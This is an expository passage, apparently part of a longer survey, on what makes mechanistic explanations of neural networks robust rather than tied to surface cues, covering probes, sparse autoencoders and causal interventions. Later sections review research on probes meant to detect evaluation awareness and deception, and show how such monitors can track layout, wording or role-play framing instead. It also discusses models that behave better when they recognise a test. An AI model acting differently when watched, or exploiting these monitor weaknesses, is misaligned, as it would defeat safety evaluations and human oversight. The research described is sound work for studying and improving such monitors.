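# What makes a mechanistic explanation of a neural network robust rather than tied to surface cues

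## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and how a surface cue can pass for it

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network is an account of how parts inside the network produce some behaviour. Researchers who propose one name the parts, describe what they compute, and may also state which inputs the explanation covers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations, now mostly in language models. A persistent problem is that an explanation can fit every input researchers have tried and still be wrong. A common cause is a surface cue, which is a property of an input's form, such as a word, layout, length or template, that accompanies the content of interest but that an experimenter could change without changing that content. As long as the cue and the content appear together, an explanation based on the wrong one makes the same predictions as an explanation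 based on the right one.

### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a much-studied test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The correct next word is "Mary".

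The computation runs through a stack of layers. The numbers that any part of the network produces while processing an input are that part's activations. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that heads mostly carry information from one token position to another, while MLPs mostly transform the information at a single position. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later layers read. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. For the sentence above, it might be a group of heads that detect the repeated name and bring the other name to the final position.

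A feature is a direction or a unit in the activations to which researchers assign a meaning, for instance "this name has occurred before". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read such a property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, it approximates an activation $h$ by

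$$\hat{h} = b + Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a constant offset and $z$ is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. Training rewards a small error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and a sparse $z$. Meaning does not enter into it. The labels come later, from people or other models who look at the inputs on which a feature is active, and those inputs may share a word or a format as well as a topic.

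Reading activations shows what information they contain, but researchers change them to find out what depends on them. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, researchers can take a head's activation from the sentence that ends "Mary gave the bottle to", where the answer is "John", and insert it into the original run. If the output moves from "Mary" towards "John", the answer depends on something in that activation.

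### Where, what and scope

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. In their example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that there are four right angles. The explanation consists of these steps and a map from each step to particular neurons. A third part, which is easy to leave unstated, is the explanation's scope, the range of inputs and conditions it covers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples, and Barez and colleagues fix the scope in the first step of their evaluation protocol.

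This division matches older usage in the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this definition to the field. The entities correspond to the "where", the organised activities to the "what", and a carefully described phenomenon to the "scope". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that a valid explanation must trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield predictions that could fail.

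A claim can be wrong in any of its three parts. Suppose someone proposes that a certain late head copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence about Mary and John. The claim is wrong about where the copying happens if another head does it and this head's activations are only correlated. It is wrong about what the head does if the head copies whichever name came first, which in this sentence is the recipient's. It is wrong about scope if the head copies the recipient's name only in sentences that mention the recipient first.

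The hardest of these errors to notice is finding the right component but misidentifying what it does, because an experiment has apparently confirmed the claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does), using an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird's song, but the song comes back after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed regions downstream, so its immediate effect didn't reliably show what the silenced region does. Similarly, after researchers ablate an attention head in a neural network, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect of an ablation therefore mixes the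 head's contribution with the rest of the network's reaction.

### Two bits that always agree

In the smallest case where a surface cue passes for content, each input has a content bit and a cue bit, and the network outputs one bit.

| Content bit | Cue bit | Output of a network that follows the content | Output of a network that follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
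| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each input has a content value and a cue value, each 0 or 1, and the network's output follows the content. If a researcher observes only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), the explanations "it follows the content" and "it follows the cue" both predict the output correctly 100% of the time. Even ten thousand more observations of these two inputs would not distinguish them. On (0,1) and (1,0), where content and cue differ, the content explanation is correct 100% of the time and the cue explanation 0%.

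Looking inside the network does not by itself show which explanation is right. Suppose that the output simply copies one hidden unit, and that a researcher patches this unit's activation from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0). The output flips from 0 to 1, which confirms which unit controls the output. But both explanations predict this flip, because the two inputs differ in both bits. If the donor input is (1,0) instead, the output flips if the unit holds the content and stays at 0 if it holds the cue. A causal experiment, like passive observation, can separate the explanations only if it uses inputs for which their predictions differ.

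Suppose instead that the network follows the cue. The observations on (0,0) and (1,1) stay the same, but the scores on the mismatched inputs swap, so the explanation that names the cue is now the robust one. Whether an explanation is robust depends on how well it matches the network, and if the network uses a shallow method, the true explanation is shallow too. An analyst who dismisses every cue-based explanation as superficial will get such networks wrong.

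In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) applied this design to image classifiers. They trained networks on images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all indicated the class equally well, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed. With three classes, a network that follows colour alone matches the colour label every time and the shape label a third of the time, by chance. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer scored near 100% for colour and about 33% for every other cue, so "it classifies by colour" is a robust explanation of those networks. In a second experiment, with photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the label perfectly in training, but none of them accounted for the networks' perfect score on images where the cues agreed. Mismatched inputs can only separate cues that someone thought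 to vary, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used a further cue that nobody had labelled.

In natural data, cue and content usually agree in most cases but not all, so a wrong explanation can still predict most of a network's outputs. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes images in which an object's texture matches its class with a probability $p$ set by the experimenter. If $p$ is 0.95 and a network classifies purely by object, then "it classifies by texture" still predicts 95% of its outputs. An average over all images hides the explanation's failures, so the protocol includes separate scores for images where texture and object conflict, and for images with most of the texture or most of the object removed.

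### How a cue enters an explanation

In the two-bit case, the explanation could be wrong in either direction. Real cases also include networks where the cue selects which method the network uses. Each of these cases needs a different repair.

Sometimes an explanation depends on a cue that the network does not use. Saliency maps, heat maps meant to mark the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, were an early example. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes tests in which experimenters reset a network's parameters to random values or trained it on shuffled labels. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, which often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People also find edges striking, so these maps would have looked convincing for almost any network.

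In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, so the cue affected the answer. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it, and tested whether the cue's identity also plays a part in computing that reply. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.95), and intervening on it had more effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. However, a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes that the cue's role in the reply is "not established"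 rather than that the cue is "unused", since it could act along a route that nobody tested. A fourth model passed on one measure, though the edits to it were unequal in size.

The opposite error is to mistake a surface cue that the network does use for something deeper. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state itself, from its content, what that state stands for. An analyst can locate the vehicle correctly and misstate the content. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. Accuracy was 92 to 97% without the negation and 45 to 58% with it, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". They attribute many of these errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words that go with "fly" whether or not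 a negation precedes it. Someone who had studied only the affirmative prompts could have misstated the content by describing those heads as finding an animal that fits the description, and every affirmative prompt would have been consistent with that account.

The same models do process negation elsewhere. In at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the correct direction, but too weakly to put the correct answer ahead. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the attention modules from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69% with the best layer for each model. This is still far below the affirmative scores, so the shortcut heads cause some of the errors but probably not all of them. Two mechanisms compete in these networks, so neither "the model ignores negation" nor "the model understands negation" is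 a good explanation.

A cue can also determine which mechanism runs. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts about a giver and a recipient, varying the order of the names and the surface wording. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into many smaller groups by wording. When the recipient comes second in GPT-2 Small's prompt ("Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"), four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and a late head uses that mark to select her. This cannot work when the recipient comes first, so the same late head then relies on more general signals about sentence structure. A language model generated the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the grouping of the circuits does not depend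 on them.

Here the explanation needs a condition, because the model does one computation for one order of names and a different one for the other. Neither "it follows the content" nor "it follows the cue" covers both cases. How often researchers need such conditions depends on how finely they describe the mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions and worked examples for the same task share on average 73% of one class of attention heads, which suggests that the two formats use much of the same mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points the other way. Its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on other variants of their own task in fewer than half of the pairs tested. These results are compatible, because a list of heads may still hold after a change of format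 even if a description of their inputs does not. Franco and colleagues, for example, found the late head at work in both groups but receiving different information in each.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. Here $h$ stands for the activations at some layer and $y$ for the outcome, refusal or compliance.

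Activations $h$ are associated with refusal $y$ if $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. A successful probe shows such an association, so one can read refusal from the probed layer. This is not enough to conclude that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that influences both the probed activations and the outcome.

In an intervention, an experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and lets the rest of the network run. The resulting distribution of outputs is written $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$. If refusals become more frequent, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues claim no more than this. The result does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal).

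A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on the prompt $x_0$, with activations $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$, we can ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. An average effect cannot answer this, since a moderate average may come from an edit that has a large effect on some prompts and none on others. A network is a program, so anyone can rerun the same prompt with the edit in place, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires stating what stays fixed while the one thing changes. They leave it as an open problem when activation patching meets that requirement.

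Papers often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had shown. They judged by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure measures wording, not the share of false findings. The wording still matters because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature may predict sentiment, steer a text's sentiment when someone edits the feature, or mediate the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test.

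Intervening on the network does not by itself solve the problem of the two bits. Patching between (0,0) and (1,1) is an intervention, but the inputs differ in both bits, so the result is consistent with both explanations. For real concepts, Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which only one of them changes. A robust explanation needs both a causal experiment and inputs for which the rival explanations make different predictions.

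### The criteria

Researchers have proposed a number of criteria for telling a robust explanation from one tied to a cue. The main ones are these.

- Causal use: changing the proposed part changes the behaviour in the way the explanation predicts, and by more than a comparable control change does.
- Specificity: the part responds to the named content rather than to its usual companions, and intervening on it leaves unrelated behaviours alone.
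- Sufficiency: the proposed part produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else.
- Necessity: the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the part.
- Invariance: the explanation stays accurate across a stated range of templates, formats, domains or languages.
- Uniqueness: no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

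## Probes: information that can be read out versus information the network uses

A property is decodable from a network's activations if a probe can predict it from them, preferably on inputs the probe wasn't trained on. Decodability is easy to test, so many claims about what a network represents start with a probe, and some have no other evidence. But a high score doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that the probe is detecting the property itself rather than something correlated with it.

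Most probes are linear. They compute a score $w^\top a + b$ from an activation vector $a$, using weights $w$ and an offset $b$ learned in training. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A common measure of success is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

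A network can contain information that it does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the network's task does not require. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

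A probe can also score well without having found the property at all. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for part of speech that may be picking up word frequency, which correlates with it. The survey adds that a flexible enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to catch this second problem. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the method, the experimenter gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word recurs, and trains a probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, so a probe that merely memorises words has low selectivity. Control tasks don't help against surface cues, though. Word frequency is in the activations, and a probe that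 relies on it would have high selectivity because it would do well on the real task and badly on the control task.

### Decoding from directions the network ignores

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and accuracy does not tell us which direction, if any, the model uses. Accuracy can be a very poor guide to this. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19", so that its next token was the digit for the decade. To test a direction, they took the activations for one person and replaced only the component along that direction with another person's value. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade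 should move towards the second person's.

An ordinary least-squares regression decoded birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.067 on a scale where their variance is 1. But intervening along its direction did not bring the predicted decade any closer to the second person's, leaving the intervention error at 13.7. A ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded worse, with an error of 0.25, but its direction reduced the intervention error to 7.1. A direction trained on the outcome of interventions reduced it to 6.4, although it decoded worst of the three.

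The formula for the weights explains how this can happen. Take a direction $v$ among the principal components of the activations, with variance $\sigma_v^2$ across $n$ examples, and let $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ be its covariance with the target $f$ in those examples. The regression gives it the weight

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty and is zero for ordinary least squares. Even a direction unrelated to birth year will have some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_v \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty its weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ shrinks. Ordinary regression can therefore put its largest weights on directions in which the activations barely vary, and those directions may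 do nothing in the network. The penalty stops the denominator from getting too small.

Overfitting does not fully explain these results, because Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could enumerate every input of up to eight tokens, leaving no sampling noise to fit. In that transformer, the ordinary probe's decoding error was about 40 times lower than the ridge probe's, but its intervention error was about 110 times higher. Overfitting could still have inflated the original decoding scores, since they measured decoding on the same 8,000 prompts they had used to fit 4,096 weights, and a regression of that size would explain about half the variance of a purely random target. They also chose the ridge penalty using the intervention results, so ridge regression's success doesn't show that someone with only decoding scores would have found the right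 direction.

Another way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see how the network's behaviour changes. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter deletes the directions from which a probe can read the property, then compares the effect on behaviour with that of deleting the same number of random directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made a finer version of this comparison within a single probe. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether factual statements were true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They broke down the direction of an existing truth probe into the features of a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top 16 features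 in the two rankings had only 2 in common.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both of the longer lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. The first group was expected to have a larger effect because its features were chosen partly by their influence on the answer. On statements held out from the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. So the features that only the probe weights heavily do affect the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most, even for a probe direction that influences the model's behaviour.

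### Evaluation awareness and the layout of a test

A probe may also detect features that usually accompany a property rather than the property itself. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, provides a well-controlled example. A model that behaved better when it recognised a test would make safety evaluations misleading, so researchers have tried to read this recognition from activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes built from the difference between average activations in testing and deployment contexts. It compares them with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. These baselines don't cover layout, which could also distinguish the two contexts, since many tests are multiple-choice questions in a fixed template and users seldom write like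 that.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context (evaluation or deployment) from format (benchmark or free-form) by using prompts from all four combinations. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The free-form deployment prompts were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Devbunova used substitutes for the other two combinations. For deployment in benchmark format, a language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For free-form evaluation, Devbunova used the opening turns of dialogues in MuTual, a test of dialogue comprehension.

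A probe could have separated benchmark questions from user messages by length, since their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of user messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. Only these two cells are matched for length; the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against free-form user messages, and a second probe on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

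| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Probe with format decorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows layout almost perfectly. It does not respond to tone, since it still classified nearly all user messages as deployment when they were rewritten in an academic style without a template. The pattern was the same at other layers. The size of the effect depended on cleaning the rewritten prompts. Some rewrites had included an answer, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

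The labels are a problem, however, because "deployment" on a rewritten message records where the text came from, which the model has no access to. A question with four lettered options usually is a test, so even a model that is very good at recognizing tests might classify the rewritten message as one. The 94.5% shows that the probe's output depends on layout, but the model may still have other information about being tested, a possibility Devbunova explicitly leaves open.

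For the second probe, Devbunova balanced the cue across both labels, which is the right idea because it removes any reward for relying on that cue. It is much less clear whether this probe learned context. The test set was a random fifth of the pooled prompts, so every test prompt came from a source the probe had already seen, and each source carried only one label. A probe that recognised the sources would get the same scores. The MuTual result strongly supports this reading. An opening line of dialogue, cut off from the question about it, contains little or nothing to mark it as a test, yet the probe classified 100% of these lines as evaluation. It could have done so from their short length or scripted style.

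The results on unfamiliar sources also fit this reading. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These requests resemble what a malicious user might type, so a probe for context could reasonably miss many of them. Still, neither probe correctly classified any evaluation prompts from a new source, and the 100% on MuTual appeared only once MuTual was in the training set.

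Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split can overstate the performance of probes that detect malicious prompts. The data came from 18 datasets, most of them entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a prompt's label could often be predicted from its dataset. With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912, and for one dataset accuracy was 25 points lower than on a test set from the same source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. None of the standard corrections Fomin tried, including reweighting the examples and projecting out the directions that identify datasets, closed the gap. A decorrelated probe for evaluation awareness would need the same kind of test, with several sources in each cell and some sources held out of training.

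Models also rely mostly on layout when they make the judgement themselves. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 32 open-weight models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, slightly below chance, compared with 0.644 on ordinary transcripts.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that a format-independent representation exists. They trained probes on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them about testing and half ordinary requests. The probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions that made the models' own answers much worse. They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a direction to its activations while it ran. Steering along the evaluation direction changed the results of three tasks, and random directions did not. This is good evidence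 that the direction affects behaviour, but weaker evidence about what it represents, because steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply with more harmful requests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

### A direction that depends on the experimenter's wording

Another remedy is to build the direction from matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs with the same task, style, length and topic that differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. It then tests the direction on four separate datasets. This design removes the layout problem and the overlap between training and test sources, but researchers still have to choose the wording.

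In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to compute it. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, then put the same task text in all of them. Each of the 36 pairings gives a direction, which is the difference between the average activations under the two framings. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUC on the SAD questions departs from 0.5 at the best layer. Researchers have used such scores in published studies to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two of those studies found opposite trends.

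Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, score and model size correlated positively for 21 pairings of evaluation and deployment framings and negatively for 15. With the evaluation framing fixed, changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. The slopes largely reproduced on separate halves of the test questions, so they reflect the wording, even though correlations over four models are usually too noisy to interpret. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much of the rest came from models responding differently to different framings. Adding framings can average this out, but adding test questions cannot.

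The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different framings averaged 0.37. That average is still well above what unrelated directions would have in a space with so many dimensions, and about 27% of the variance among directions was common to all framings. The common part could represent evaluation, though most of any single direction is something else.

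Noël also found that a classifier using only word counts, without a language model, separated the two classes of SAD questions with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked one class, and "write" and "message" marked the other. Nayan and colleagues obtained their high probe scores on the same questions, so those scores may partly reflect vocabulary that survived the rewording. Noël built directions without any evaluation content by randomly swapping which member of each training pair counted as "evaluation". Scored in the same way, these directions reached 70 to 116% of the values in one published study. Another study found that scores rise with model size. That finding held after the one correction Noël could apply to it, which lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56.

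Noël's main estimates come from four models of one family, and the framings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers write. Two other model families showed the same reversal of sign, but with very different magnitudes. The result is about the measurement and doesn't settle whether models represent being tested. It does mean that one wording is too few to compare models. Noël estimates that about nine are needed, if models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

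### False alarms from deception probes

Negative controls test a probe's specificity more directly. They are inputs that share the suspected cues but lack the property the probe is meant to detect, so a specific probe should give them low scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, wrote such inputs for two deception probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One probe's training examples showed the model completing facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other's showed it playing characters with a reason to lie.

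In the new inputs, the model produces falsehoods, or repeats someone else's, without trying to mislead the user. It answers sarcastically, plays a game of "wrong answers only", or speaks as a medieval peasant with a peasant's beliefs. In the recital test, it plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student who tells a teacher, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In other tests, it translates or paraphrases a lie from fiction. Every response counts as honest, so any response that a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

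| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| Visiting alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

A probe that flags nearly every sarcastic remark and rehearsed line as deceptive cannot be detecting intent to deceive. It is less clear what it does detect, though Gupta and colleagues suggest role-play framing, false information or the topic of deception. None of these alone explains all the results in the table, because a translated lie contains the same falsehood as a recited one but was flagged far less often. Part of the difference may arise because Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's output over the whole response, and the translations and paraphrases often include harmless remarks around the lie.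 The alien is also a doubtful control for falsehood, because in the published sample it correctly names Russia as a very large country.

The medieval peasant example shows how much the training data matter. Both probes are labelled "deception" and use the same model, but they give almost completely different results on the same responses. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions, and a probe trained with sarcasm and recital among its honest examples might well do better. That probe would need new controls for cues that the added examples did not cover.

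### Truth under typos and translation

The failures so far could all lie with the probes. The network may represent truth or deception cleanly, and researchers may have trained their probes on data too narrow to find that representation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* to test the representation itself. They used ten models from four families and four datasets of true and false statements or answers. They altered the text by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating statements, reordering words to sound like Yoda, or translating into French and Spanish.

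Most studies of robustness train a probe on clean statements and test it on altered ones. If the probe fails, the activations for altered statements may still separate true from false along a direction it was not trained to find. Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on held-out statements with the same alteration. If this probe fails, a probe of its kind cannot separate true from false well even with suitable training examples, so the information has become less accessible in the activations. The researchers used a linear probe, a small neural network, and a third method that uses no activations, only the probability the model gives to the answer "correct" when asked about the statement.

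Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues retrained their probes, the probes separated true from false negated statements as well as they had separated the original ones. Only the method based on the model's stated answer did worse under negation. The earlier probes therefore failed even though the model's representation still distinguished true statements from false ones.

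Other alterations did lower the scores of retrained probes. On simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, and all three declined as typos, punctuation and unusual word order made the text stranger. Restricting the MMLU questions to those the model answered correctly did not make the decline less steep. The decline varied widely between models. With the neural-network probe on the simple statements, its slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. A slope can also be shallow because the initial score was already low. Llama 3.2 1B began at an AUC of 0.59, little above chance, so Haller and colleagues left it out of their comparison of model sizes.

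Retraining doesn't remove every alternative explanation. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so the separation may have moved to a layer they did not check. Some alterations may also damage the content. A typo in the name of a chemical element can leave a reader unsure what the statement claims, and a machine translation can be wrong. The safest conclusion is that, for most of these models, truth becomes harder to read at a given layer when the form of the text changes. The study did not test by intervention how much the network relies on the information there.

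Haller and colleagues go further and attribute the decline to distance from the training data. They measure that distance by perplexity, the average surprise of the model at each token. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after the preceding ones. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, they could check this measure against how often short sequences from the statements occur in that text. Across twelve versions of one dataset the correlation was −0.69, in the expected direction.

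Perplexity is an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliarity. Translation barely changed perplexity but markedly lowered the AUC, so something else must explain that drop. Typos raise perplexity, but they also make text harder to understand, and a correlation with perplexity cannot separate these two effects. Differences between topics do not fit an explanation based on unfamiliarity well either. Questions on electrical engineering had higher perplexity than those on American history, yet the separation of true from false held up better for them. The decline under altered text is well supported for most of the models, but there is much less support for the claim that resemblance to training data explains it.

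Some evidence also suggests that truth directions carry over to new material. Haller and colleagues cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who argue that truth is represented linearly and consistently across tasks, and later work that found transfer between tasks requiring similar skills. But they also list several studies in which truth probes failed on new datasets or domains. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark also used interventions to test whether their directions were relevant, and Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a truth subspace that accounts for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. These findings are compatible with the results on typos, because a direction may carry over from statements about cities to statements about chemical elements when the sentences are short and well formed, yet still work badly on misspelt ones.

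An effect on behaviour also does not settle what such a direction represents. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that the probe of Bürger and colleagues shared with the model, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The answers did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted this as the removal of a truth signal that had favoured "True", but the same shift would occur if some of those features simply promoted the word "True".

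## Features named after a concept but triggered by words

Researchers choose the property a probe looks for in advance, but they name the features of a sparse autoencoder only after reading texts on which each feature fires (has an activation above zero). These names can be wrong in the same way as a probe's label. A feature is specific to a concept if it fires when the concept appears without its usual words and does not fire when those words appear without the concept.

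Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Token Scale* with backtracking, the revision of a plan that has run into trouble. A feature for backtracking should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which doesn't contain the word "wait", but not on "Please wait by the entrance", which does. A feature for the word should do the reverse. The two features would look much the same in transcripts of models that reason in writing, because "wait" often comes just before a change of plan.

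### Neuron 221

The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and read the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections. The collections contained about 625,000 sentences in total and consisted of Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

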